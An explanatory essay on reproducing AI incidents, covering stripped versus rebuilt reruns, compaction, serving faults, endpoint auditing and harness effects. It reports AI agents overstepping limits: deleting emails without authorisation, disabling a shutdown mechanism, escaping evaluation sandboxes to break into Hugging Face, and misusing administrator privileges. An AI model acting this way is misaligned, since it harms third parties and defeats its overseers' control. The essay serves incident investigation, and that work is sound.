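# Reproducing AI incidents: stripped-down reruns versus full deployment conditions

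## What a deployed AI run consists of, and how a rerun can mislead

Reproducing an AI incident means running an AI system again to see whether it repeats something harmful it did in real use. Investigators who can trigger a fault at will can study it and later test a repair, just as programmers do with a program that crashes. Most of the cases that follow concern AI agents, systems that act through software tools (a search engine, a payment service, a file system) as well as answering in text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event in which the use of an agent causes harm, directly or indirectly. According to the paper, an investigator reconstructing an incident needs the complete inputs to the model and the exact version of the model and system.

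In a first attempt to reproduce an incident, an engineer often copies the customer's message out of a log, sends it to the model and reads the reply. The original episode, with everything that shaped it, is the *deployed run*. The engineer's attempt is a *stripped rerun*, because it leaves out one or more parts of the original. A *rebuilt run* restores every part that the records allow. A stripped rerun of a present-day agent can lose a great deal, because the deployed run has so many parts.

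### One run, step by step

A deployed AI run centres on a language model, which takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words, each coded as a number) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats. The values that govern the draw are the *sampling settings*. The best known is temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. A *model snapshot* is one fixed set of the model's numerical weights. A product name can refer to different snapshots over time, because the company can replace the weights and keep the name.

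On each call, the model can use only the input it receives, called its *context*. The software that assembles the context is called the *harness*. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Before the user's first message, Codex places general instructions written for the particular model, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any instructions from the user's configuration files, and a description of the working directory. OpenAI's server adds a system message and fixes the order of the opening items. The user may have written only the message that follows this material.

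A customer-service agent works the same way. Its *system prompt* is the set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and that customers usually never see. Some harnesses also add memory. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that save notes outside the context and load them later, so text from last week's session can affect what the agent does today.

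The model's output is either a reply or a request to use a tool. If it is a request, the harness runs the tool, adds the *tool result* to the context and calls the model again with the longer context. This loop continues until the model replies to the user. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and that when the user writes again, the harness sends the model the whole history along with the new message.

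Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, models a run of this sort as a series of random draws that ends in an outcome $y$. At each step $k$,

$$a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_k), \qquad s_{k+1} = (s_k, a_k, o_k).$$

Here $s_k$ is the state from which the agent acts at step $k$ (system prompt, tool definitions, full message history), $a_k$ is the action the model draws from its probability distribution $\pi$ given that state, $o_k$ is the tool result, and $y$ scores the run's outcome from 0 to 1. Each state contains the earlier actions and results, so a different search result at step two changes the distribution at every later step. An engineer who reruns the agent from the customer's message alone puts it in a different state, so its actions come from a different distribution. Even if the engineer restores $s_k$ exactly, the model can draw a different action. Shah points out that the output of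 models on shared servers can vary even at temperature 0, where the sampler always takes the most likely token.

Every model has a maximum input length. When a conversation nears it, the harness shortens the earlier part, typically by having a model write a summary. This is called *compaction*. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the agent sends only the compacted version in later steps, so whatever the summary omitted never reaches the model again in that session. The chat log that a customer or support manager can read may therefore contain sentences that were not in the context when the agent acted.

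### An invented incident

The following incident is invented, and it will serve as the running example.

A shop runs a support agent with an instruction in its system prompt to follow the refund limit on the shop's policy page. That limit used to be 500 dollars and is now 100. An earlier message in the conversation gave the new limit, but the harness compacted the conversation when it ran long, and the summary left out that message. When the customer asks for 480 dollars back, the agent calls its search tool, which returns an outdated copy of the policy page with the 500-dollar limit. The agent then issues the refund.

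In the deployed run, the context set a refund limit, and the 480 dollars the model refunded was within it. An engineer investigates with a stripped-down rerun that includes only the same model, the customer's message and the refund tool. The model refunds 480 dollars again, and the engineer concludes that it is too compliant and pays out whatever a customer asks for. That is a fair description of the rerun, where nothing in the context sets a limit, but not of the deployed run.

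There is good evidence that an agent can lose a message this way. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a test inspired by a reported case of an agent deleting someone's emails. They had an agent review an inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction not to act until the user said so. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message prompted the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction.

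That result came from one model with one compaction prompt, so the 30 per cent figure may not carry over to other agents, though the pattern probably does, at least in direction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in recorded sessions between real users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. A refund limit is an instruction about what not to do.

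### Two levels of mechanism

The *mechanism* of a failure is the chain of causes that produced it in a given run, and the term covers two levels. One is the cause in the input, meaning the part of the context without which the failure would not have happened. An investigator can test for it by editing the context and counting how often the failure recurs. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", although the arithmetic did not treat them as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigators renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell to 1 response in 30.

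The other level is the computation inside the model that turns those tokens into that action. Karvonen and colleagues expressly leave it aside, and their results suggest why an incident investigator will often have to do the same. They gave an AI agent three tools that read a model's internal activations and asked it to predict which prompt edits would change the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of the tools than an agent that had only the transcript. The tools could only read activations, so the result is little guide to methods that alter them directly. For now, though, editing the input usually gives firmer evidence than examining the model's internals.

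Both levels matter in the refund case. The input contained an outdated page with a 500-dollar limit, and inside the model, that figure may have influenced the decision to pay. But the model might have paid without the page, based on the customer's request alone, in which case the engineer's diagnosis was right by luck. The deployed transcript would read the same either way, so someone has to change the page and see whether the refund changes.

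Reading a transcript is also a poor way to locate causes because the step that stands out may not be where the failure began. Shah's example is another support agent, which issues a refund after a customer's message includes an instruction to ignore the rules. The refund call stands out, but it only carries out a decision made in the previous step, and Shah thinks this is usually the case. When researchers asked language models to read failed runs and identify the responsible step, the best accuracy Shah cites was about 14 per cent.

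### Three ways for a rerun to mislead

A stripped-down rerun can mislead when the failure does not recur. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*, describe a hypothetical stockbroking agent. A user asks to sell $1,000 worth of stock, but the agent enters 1,000 as the number of shares and, at $190 a share, sells $190,000 worth. The developer takes the prompt from the logs and reruns it several times, and it works each time. Chawla and Koul comment that a successful retry is little evidence that the next customer is safe. Each rerun samples a new output, so it can succeed by chance alone.

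Missing context can also explain a failure to reproduce an incident, and then more retries won't help. Karvonen and colleagues found a model that invented a file name for a tool call because of a system-prompt rule to respond with "NO other text". Without the rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. A rerun without the system prompt would therefore not have reproduced the invented file name.

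The failure can also persist at a different rate. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together on web tasks, and reran each one three times by two methods. Starting over from the original task, with the same model at temperature 0, reproduced the same failure in 67.97 per cent of attempts. *Prefix replay*, which feeds the system its recorded history up to the step where the failure began and lets it continue live from there, reproduced it in 80.78 per cent. The advantage grew with the amount of history restored, from about 10 percentage points with two or three steps reused to nearly 26 with nine or more. A language model judged whether each rerun showed the same failure. A check of 72 of its judgments confirmed five errors, all of them genuine reproductions that it had missed, which does not weaken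 the comparison much.

Nobody deliberately removed anything in those full reruns, but the system made its earlier choices again, often differently, which is enough to shift the rate. This can mislead a team testing a repair. When Luan and colleagues restarted failed runs without any repair, 6.90 per cent produced an accepted answer within three attempts. A team that had edited a prompt beforehand would have credited the edit. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 runs that had originally succeeded, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

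A rerun can also produce a *wrong-cause reproduction*, in which the same visible failure occurs through a different mechanism. By the engineer's reading, the refund rerun may be an example. Luan and colleagues found milder versions. In one of their cases, the original system got a normal response from Wikipedia's servers and failed anyway, while in the replay Wikipedia refused the request because it was receiving too many. They note that such reruns can fall into the same broad failure category as the original but fail in a different way. They did not count them as reproductions, though a looser scoring rule would have.

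Wrong-cause reproduction is the hardest of these results to notice, mostly because it looks like success. If the failure vanishes in the rerun, the investigator knows to keep looking for what is missing. If the failure rate shifts, someone can detect it by comparing failure counts with those from reruns of a rebuilt run. But if the agent refunds 480 dollars in both the log and the rerun, the outcome gives no reason to look further. Stripping down the run also makes this coincidence more likely than it sounds, because it removes the restraints along with whatever prompted the failure. A model with a refund tool and no rules may issue the refund because it has no reason to refuse.

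The more general difficulty is that many explanations can fit the same act, which the Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* sums up as "behavior underdetermines motivation". The post lists ten cases in which an alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent cause. In one, models working on maths problems disabled the mechanism that would shut them down, against instructions, which looked like self-preservation. The investigators found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, and the behaviour disappeared once the prompt settled the question. The ten cases were chosen to make this point, so they don't show how often first explanations are wrong, but they do show that competent people can explain a behaviour wrongly even when it is reproducible.

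An engineer who misidentifies the cause will choose the wrong repair, and the rerun will make that repair look successful. If the shop adds an instruction to refuse any refund when no limit is available, the stripped rerun ends in a refusal and the engineer closes the case. The deployed agent, which has a 500-dollar limit on the page it reads, would presumably go on refunding 480 dollars.

### The order of work

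When reproducing an AI incident, it is safer to rebuild the full deployment conditions first, rerun, test the suspected cause, and only then simplify. Programmers learn to start with the smallest example that shows the fault, which works well when the same input gives the same output.

Rebuilding the run comes first because every later step compares something with it. Shah's method of changing one step and watching the outcome requires the exact state at that step. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also treats a replicable incident as a precondition for clean experiments, and calls replicability "far from given". The post says someone must at least have kept the message history and snapshots of the file system, and even these may not be enough if the agent was using live outside services. If the records have gaps, the investigator can only partly rebuild the run and should know which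 parts are guesses.

The investigator then reruns the session enough times to estimate how often the incident recurs, since a single run could repeat it or fail to repeat it by chance. In Wang and colleagues' inbox sessions, the summary lost the instruction 75 times, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those. An investigator who restored the right context and ran it once would probably have seen no deletions.

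*Why did my model do that?*, an earlier Alignment Forum post on such investigations, recommends first reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts) for possible explanations, then changing the prompt or the environment to see which hold up. For the refund agent, the possible explanations include the outdated page, the lost message and a general readiness to pay.

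Simplifying comes last because the investigator first has to learn what a smaller case must preserve. A short version that still refunds 480 dollars is easy to produce, and the engineer had one on the first attempt. To be useful, a short version has to issue the refund for the cause that the tests identified, and stop when the investigator removes that cause. The engineer's original rerun may well have exposed a separate defect worth reporting, since the model refunded 480 dollars when it had no refund policy.

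## Establishing which model and serving software produced the failure

The engineer in the refund case reran the customer's message on "the same model", meaning only that the new request used the model name recorded in the log. Serving a model under that name involves a set of weights, the arithmetic used to run them, a type of chip, the software that picks a server, and often other models that screen inputs and outputs. A provider can change any of these without changing the name.

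### What a model name covers

Customers reach most commercial models through an API, an interface that takes requests over the internet and returns the model's output. An *endpoint* is one provider's address for one model. Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point at newer weights at any time. Others include a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and customers assume these refer to one fixed snapshot. If the shop's agent calls an alias and the provider repoints it before the rerun, the engineer tests a different model from the one in the incident. The newer model may refuse the refund, which makes the problem look solved, or issue it for a different reason.

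Dated model names are safer, but they don't guarantee that an endpoint stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They detected no change at any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including the dated GPT-4o. But Fireworks' endpoint for deepseek-chat-v3-0324, whose name also includes a release date, appeared to change three times between June and December 2025. That model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Of the 37 changes they suspected, 34 affected open-weight models, where users might expect the most stability.

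Even a small change to a model's weights can have unintended effects on its behaviour. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3 8B on code and then had it continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. After 42 training steps, their statistical test distinguished the altered model from the original more than half the time. An update meant to improve a model's coding could therefore also change how often it approves refunds.

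Providers also choose how many bits to use for each weight. Using 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 or 32 (*quantisation*) saves memory and money, but the rounding slightly shifts the model's probabilities. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one ranks higher, and for an agent those tokens might begin "approve" and "decline". So a quantised copy can fail where the original would succeed, or succeed where the original would fail. Both can also fail the same task in different ways. When Gao and colleagues gave coding problems to Llama-3.1 8B, the version served by Perplexity wrote incorrect code, while a 4-bit copy produced nonsense. A rerun scored only on whether the code worked would have counted these as the same failure.

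Hardware matters because each type of chip needs its own software. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, with separate optimisations for each. A bug in the TPU software cannot show up in a rerun on a GPU.

The serving software also sets defaults that a customer may never see. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint on auditing endpoints from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, starts from the premise that honest providers choose their own temperatures, default system prompts and repetition penalties, usually without documenting them. It cites a model developer whose own endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, which lowers the odds of any token already in the text. Such a setting could make an agent miscopy an order number it has to write twice, and a rerun without the penalty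 might copy it correctly every time.

A load balancer then chooses a server for each request. Customers who buy through a gateway, which passes requests on to many providers, may also not know which company answered. For the model Qwen3.8-27B on the gateway OpenRouter, *API-TAIL* counted 17 endpoints offering ordinary service and four that used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. An engineer who repeats a request through the same gateway may get an answer from a different company, at a different precision.

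Safety classifiers, separate models that screen requests and replies, can block an exchange whatever the main model would have done. An investigator who replays a harmful run through a public service may therefore mistake a block for the model's own refusal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts of a hacking incident, and that OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers hindered this work until the company gave METR access without them. Conversely, a rerun without classifiers may produce a harmful reply that the public service would have blocked.

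### Two faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's postmortem describes a fault in how the company's software selected tokens and two others that a customer could hardly have reproduced by resending a prompt.

From 5 August 2025, Anthropic misrouted some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window, the maximum length of input a model accepts. At first, about 0.8 per cent of requests were affected. On 29 August, a routine change to the load balancer increased the misrouting, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of users affected can be much larger than the share of requests because a coding agent makes many requests for each user, any of which may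 be misrouted.

The routing was also "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some users were affected much more than the average suggests. Misrouting varied by platform, peaking at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI.

The other fault began on 25 August, when the company deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers behind its own API. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, but not the versions sold through other companies' platforms. A stray Thai word points to a server fault, but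 a syntax error is harder to trace because models also make syntax errors on servers that work correctly.

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of requests reaches a faulty server, that the failure occurs there with probability $q$, and that it never occurs on a healthy server. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent reruns is

$$1 - (1 - pq)^n.$$

Even if the faulty server always produces the failure ($q = 1$), ten reruns at the August rate of 0.8 per cent have only about an 8 per cent chance of reproducing it. A 95 per cent chance would take about 370 reruns, or nearly 1,900 if the faulty server produces the failure one time in five. In the worst hour, ten reruns would have had a better than 80 per cent chance when $q = 1$. After the repair, no number of reruns would have reproduced the failure.

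With sticky routing, reruns in one session are not independent. If the session starts on a healthy server and stays there, the engineer learns little more from twenty retries than from one.

A clean rerun is therefore weak evidence against a serving fault, and a failing rerun does not show whether one occurred. The refund agent might pay out on a healthy server because of the outdated policy page, even if the original request had gone to a faulty one. It is better to compare the time, platform and model in the log with the provider's disclosures. A garbled answer from Opus 4.1 on 27 August 2025 fits the corruption fault if it came through Anthropic's own API, but not if it came through Bedrock.

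This comparison depends on the provider finding the fault, which took eight days for the corruption and several weeks for the misrouting. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls also kept engineers from reading the unreported conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

### Testing whether today's endpoint is the one that failed

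An engineer who cannot find out from the provider which model and serving software were running can compare the endpoint's current output with output from the time of the incident, or with output from published weights. Two replies to the same prompt may differ by chance, so the comparison needs many replies and a statistical test.

Gao and colleagues supplied the standard early design in 2024. They took 25 prompts, collected an average of ten replies per prompt from a reference model and ten from the endpoint, and measured how far apart the two sets were:

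$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(w, w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, w)].$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two reference replies to the same prompt, $w$ and $w'$ are two replies from the endpoint, and $k$ counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If the reference and endpoint replies come from the same distribution, they match across the two sets as often as within each set, and $D$ is close to zero. The tester can check whether a gap is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the replies between the two sets many times and recomputing $D$ each time.

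This test's median power, the chance that it detects a real difference, was 77.4 per cent against quantised models and models with watermarked output. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, at under a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Prompts that asked for code or gave instructions exposed more endpoints than Wikipedia paragraphs did, which suggests testing with traffic like the failing agent's.

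Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made regular checks far cheaper by comparing probabilities instead of text. Some endpoints return the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each of its top few tokens. Their monitor repeatedly sends the letter "x", asks for one token back, and averages each candidate token's log probability. It then compares those averages with earlier ones, using a similar shuffling test. They could detect a single step of further training in open models they had altered themselves. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, against $146 for the text comparison.

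The method has two limits that matter after an incident. Only 23 per cent of the OpenRouter endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned the log probabilities it needs, and it cannot tell new weights from new server software. The changes it detected in live endpoints are also only suspected, since nobody outside the providers knows what happened. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about these changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. One of those two, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

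*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model behind an endpoint that returns only text. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature near zero, an ordinary prompt gives the same first token every time, even after a small change in the weights. A tied prompt gives sometimes one token and sometimes the other, and a very small change in the weights can break the tie. To find tied prompts, the monitor sends random inputs three times each and keeps those that gave more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints tested. The monitor later resends the tied prompts and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. The paper reports tests on 131 endpoints and a cost one-thirtieth that of earlier text-only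 methods.

This monitoring helps only if it began before the incident, and a monitor must find new tied prompts for each endpoint. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes a fixed set of prompts that works across endpoints and stays the same after an endpoint changes, which makes it easier to start early. Most teams investigating an incident will have used neither method beforehand.

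Investigators may still have ordinary logs. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one reply per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. If the two models are the same, the endpoint's reply should be equally likely to fall at any rank among the local replies. An investigator without a local copy could adapt this test by resending each logged request from the week of the incident many times. If the endpoint has not changed, the logged replies should resemble the new ones in length, wording and choice of tool, within the normal variation between samples. This works only if the logs contain the full context of each request.

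A fault that touches a small share of traffic is much harder to catch, because most replies come from a healthy server. *API-TAIL* deals with a related problem, a provider that secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. It scores each reply by how surprising its tokens are to the claimed model:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}},$$

where $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (the negative logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ is the surprise the model would expect on average at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. The test first fits one temperature to the whole batch, so that an honest provider's unusual settings don't count against it, and then counts the replies that still score above 3.

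When the main substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the new test's power ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 across four set-ups. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on 26 real endpoints. Versions of Gao's and Zhu's tests, adapted to allow for the same range of honest settings, detected nothing in the two set-ups where the comparison was possible. The new test also failed when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's platform and queried as an ordinary user would. Its power was zero when the substitute answered 10 per cent of requests and 0.07 when it answered 25 per cent.

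None of this would have helped much with Anthropic's misrouting. The test needs the claimed model's weights, which Anthropic does not publish, and it is designed to detect text from a different model, not from the same model on a badly configured server. Even without these limits, a sample of 200 requests in early August 2025 would have included only one or two misrouted ones on average.

A positive result shows only that the endpoint has changed, and a method sensitive to one training step will pick up many changes unrelated to the failure. To connect the change to the incident, the engineer has to run the failing context on both versions, if both still exist. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a dishonest provider might recognise audit prompts and send only those to the advertised model. That is another reason to test with ordinary traffic.

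### When nobody can run the model

Customers cannot rerun a closed model once its provider has retired it. With an open-weight model, the investigator can download the weights again, but the deployed copy may have differed from them, as it did at 11 of the 31 endpoints Gao and colleagues audited. When the original endpoint is gone, saved outputs are the next best evidence. Gao and colleagues could audit Anyscale only because they had collected its replies before it closed its endpoints in August 2024.

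Investigators of the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, were left without the main model involved. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in its technical report that it stopped all training and inference with the internal model on 25 July and moved the affected checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) to restricted storage.

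Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August. They could not query the internal model. METR reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's own researchers could not either, because it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access".

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another. They could ask for more data and question OpenAI's researchers. They could also query GPT-5.6 Sol, both without cybersecurity classifiers and in a version with its guardrails removed, and they used it to analyse the transcripts. They could therefore read the agents' stated reasons, but they could not change a prompt and see whether the internal model still attacked.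 The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and nobody could have tested that on the internal model anyway.

GPT-5.6 Sol would be the obvious stand-in for a rerun. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable to Sol in scale, but trained for persistence and for work with other agents, among other things. Some of that training took place while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. Sol may therefore lack the habits that led to the incident, so if it stayed within bounds in a faithfully restored context, that would be weak evidence about the internal model. A breakout by Sol would be more informative, because it would show that the setting can lead another model to break out too.

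The incident gives some evidence of the second kind. Sol agents posted on the message board, and one of them reproduced an exploit that ran code on Hugging Face's servers. But the 95-to-5 split does not measure how prone each model was to join in, because it also depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched.

A model from the same family as the original is usually a better stand-in than an unrelated model of the same size. Gao and colleagues measured the distance between the outputs of 13 models and found that models from one family tended to resemble each other more than models of similar size did, with exceptions that included GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview of GPT-4. Even so, a related model may behave differently. OpenAI says that another internal model, which attacked its own infrastructure on 19 July, belongs to the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different post-training,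 the later stage of training that the company says shapes much of a model's behaviour.

OpenAI has since built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure when given the same kind of security tasks, but it reported the result without naming the model it tested. The lockdown makes it likely that OpenAI used a substitute, in which case the measured rate may not apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

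## Restoring the system prompt and the harness

An engineer who has found the right weights on a healthy server can still send the model a different request from the one it received during the incident. The operator (here, the shop) surrounds the customer's message with a system prompt, tool descriptions, stored notes about the customer, default settings and filters. The server also wraps each message in a fixed format used in training. Many chat logs omit most of this.

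### What the operator adds

In the refund case, removing the line about the policy page changes the agent's task from finding and applying a limit to dealing with a customer who wants 480 dollars.

Tool descriptions also shape the task. The harness gives the model a short text on what each tool does and when to use it. If the shop's description of the refund tool mentions that the payment system checks every amount, the model has a reason not to check amounts itself. An engineer who rebuilds the tool from memory with a one-line description removes that reason without noticing.

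Leaving a tool out of a rerun can create a new failure. OpenAI found that the models behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had learned in training to probe their surroundings, particularly when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. One agent had to set a post's update time on a locally hosted social media site, but its interface had no way to do this. The agent explored the machine, discovered that its browser had administrator privileges, and used them to change the time, which is the kind of result that training rewarded.

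A refund rerun that keeps the instruction to consult the policy page but drops the search tool would also give the model a task it cannot do as instructed. If the model then guessed a limit, the engineer would have caused the guess by removing the tool. Other models may react more mildly than OpenAI's did, but the engineer cannot assume they will.

If the harness adds user memory, the agent's context could include both the rules and a note that this customer once received a refund above the limit. A rerun from a fresh test account would lack that note.

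Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers or acts, often comes from the product's default rather than the user. It can affect how a model misbehaves as well as the quality of its answers. In the July tests, OpenAI gave its agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products offer, and found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the improvised message board. A rerun at a product's default effort could therefore miss a failure that appears only after a model has worked for a long time.

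Some filters, like those that OpenAI runs on cybersecurity requests, block a task before it reaches the model, and others check what the model tries to do. In Codex, an optional "auto-review" mode has a second model examine any tool call that needs elevated permissions, then block it or ask the user to confirm it. If the refund agent had a reviewer like this, a rerun without the reviewer can reproduce the agent's decision but not the reviewer's failure to stop the payment, which is also part of the incident.

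### The harness comparison at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence of how much these parts matter together. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models with ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents must build working exploits for software vulnerabilities. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access, but escaped through a flaw in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then collected Hugging Face users' login credentials that were already exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

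According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

The agents ran without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and auto-review that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI deliberately turns off some safeguards in such tests to learn what a model can do without restraints. After the incident, it used a new evaluation, built for the purpose, to compare how often a model compromised infrastructure with and without the production harness and system prompt. Including them could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold.

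OpenAI describes this result in two different ways. It first attributes a drop of "over 100x" to the ChatGPT harness and system prompt. Later, it names the Codex harness and prompt instead, and puts the tendency at under 1 per cent of the baseline, which came from the lighter, generic system prompts it uses to evaluate research models. The two figures are close enough to come from one experiment, with the product misnamed in one description, but OpenAI may also have run two experiments.

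Other reasons for caution are that OpenAI calls the Codex experiments preliminary and that "can drop" may describe the best case. Neither passage gives the underlying rates or the number of runs. The harness and the system prompt changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research set-up. Still, even a tenth of the reported effect would matter to an investigator.

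A failure from a research setting may disappear in a product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents attack outside systems in 30 per cent of runs under a light prompt, and that the production harness cuts this to 0.3 per cent. Ten reruns through the product would have about a 3 per cent chance of showing even one attack, and it would take about 1,000 reruns to raise that chance to 95 per cent. An investigator who ran ten would probably report that the incident could not be reproduced, or credit the team's latest repair with fixing it.

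The opposite mistake is to investigate a product failure without the product's restraints. If an agent in Codex damages a customer's system and the engineer reruns the task through the plain API with a two-line prompt, the failure may recur far more often than it did in deployment, but most of the failing runs may come from the missing restraints. The deployed agent failed with the restraints in place, and the stripped rerun can't show why they didn't prevent the failure. The engineer's first refund rerun, with no limit anywhere in the context, has the same flaw on a smaller scale.

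### Product changes that the API never showed

The operator's layer can also make a model perform worse. In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Claude Code had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes. One introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and the other two changed ordinary product settings. The company's API was unaffected.

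On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program looked frozen, and internal tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

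Claude Code sends the effort level as a parameter in its API request. An engineer who copied a failed task into a direct API call, with the same model, prompt and files, would have had to choose an effort level or accept the API's default. At high effort, the engineer would have seen the older, better behaviour and might have concluded that the user was mistaken.

The other setting was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic released it on 16 April with an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks, and the evaluations had shown no regressions.

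While investigating the complaints, Anthropic's engineers ran more *ablations*, removing lines from the system prompt to measure what each one did. This time they used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

A small drop on one evaluation among many could be chance, though its appearance in two models makes that less likely. A customer with one failed task and a dozen reruns also couldn't detect a drop that small. Anthropic says the length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so an engineer who tested it by itself might have seen no harm. It is safer to restore the whole system prompt first and then remove one line at a time.

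Anthropic itself had trouble reproducing the problems. Neither staff use nor its evaluations showed them at first, and because each change affected different users on different dates, the complaints looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Staff had also been using a slightly different harness from customers, which would make any customer's failure harder to see. As part of the remedy, more staff will use the exact public build of Claude Code instead of the version for testing new features.

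### Instructions that nobody meant to send

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and invoked Hitler. Several explanations circulated within days. The next day, Musk wrote that the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to Grok's training and its published instructions, which xAI had just changed to tell the bot not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

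xAI's own account came afterwards and blamed something else. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot added a set of outdated instructions to what the model received. The instructions stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot. The company removed lines and ran experiments to find which of them mattered, and it identified three. One told the bot that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

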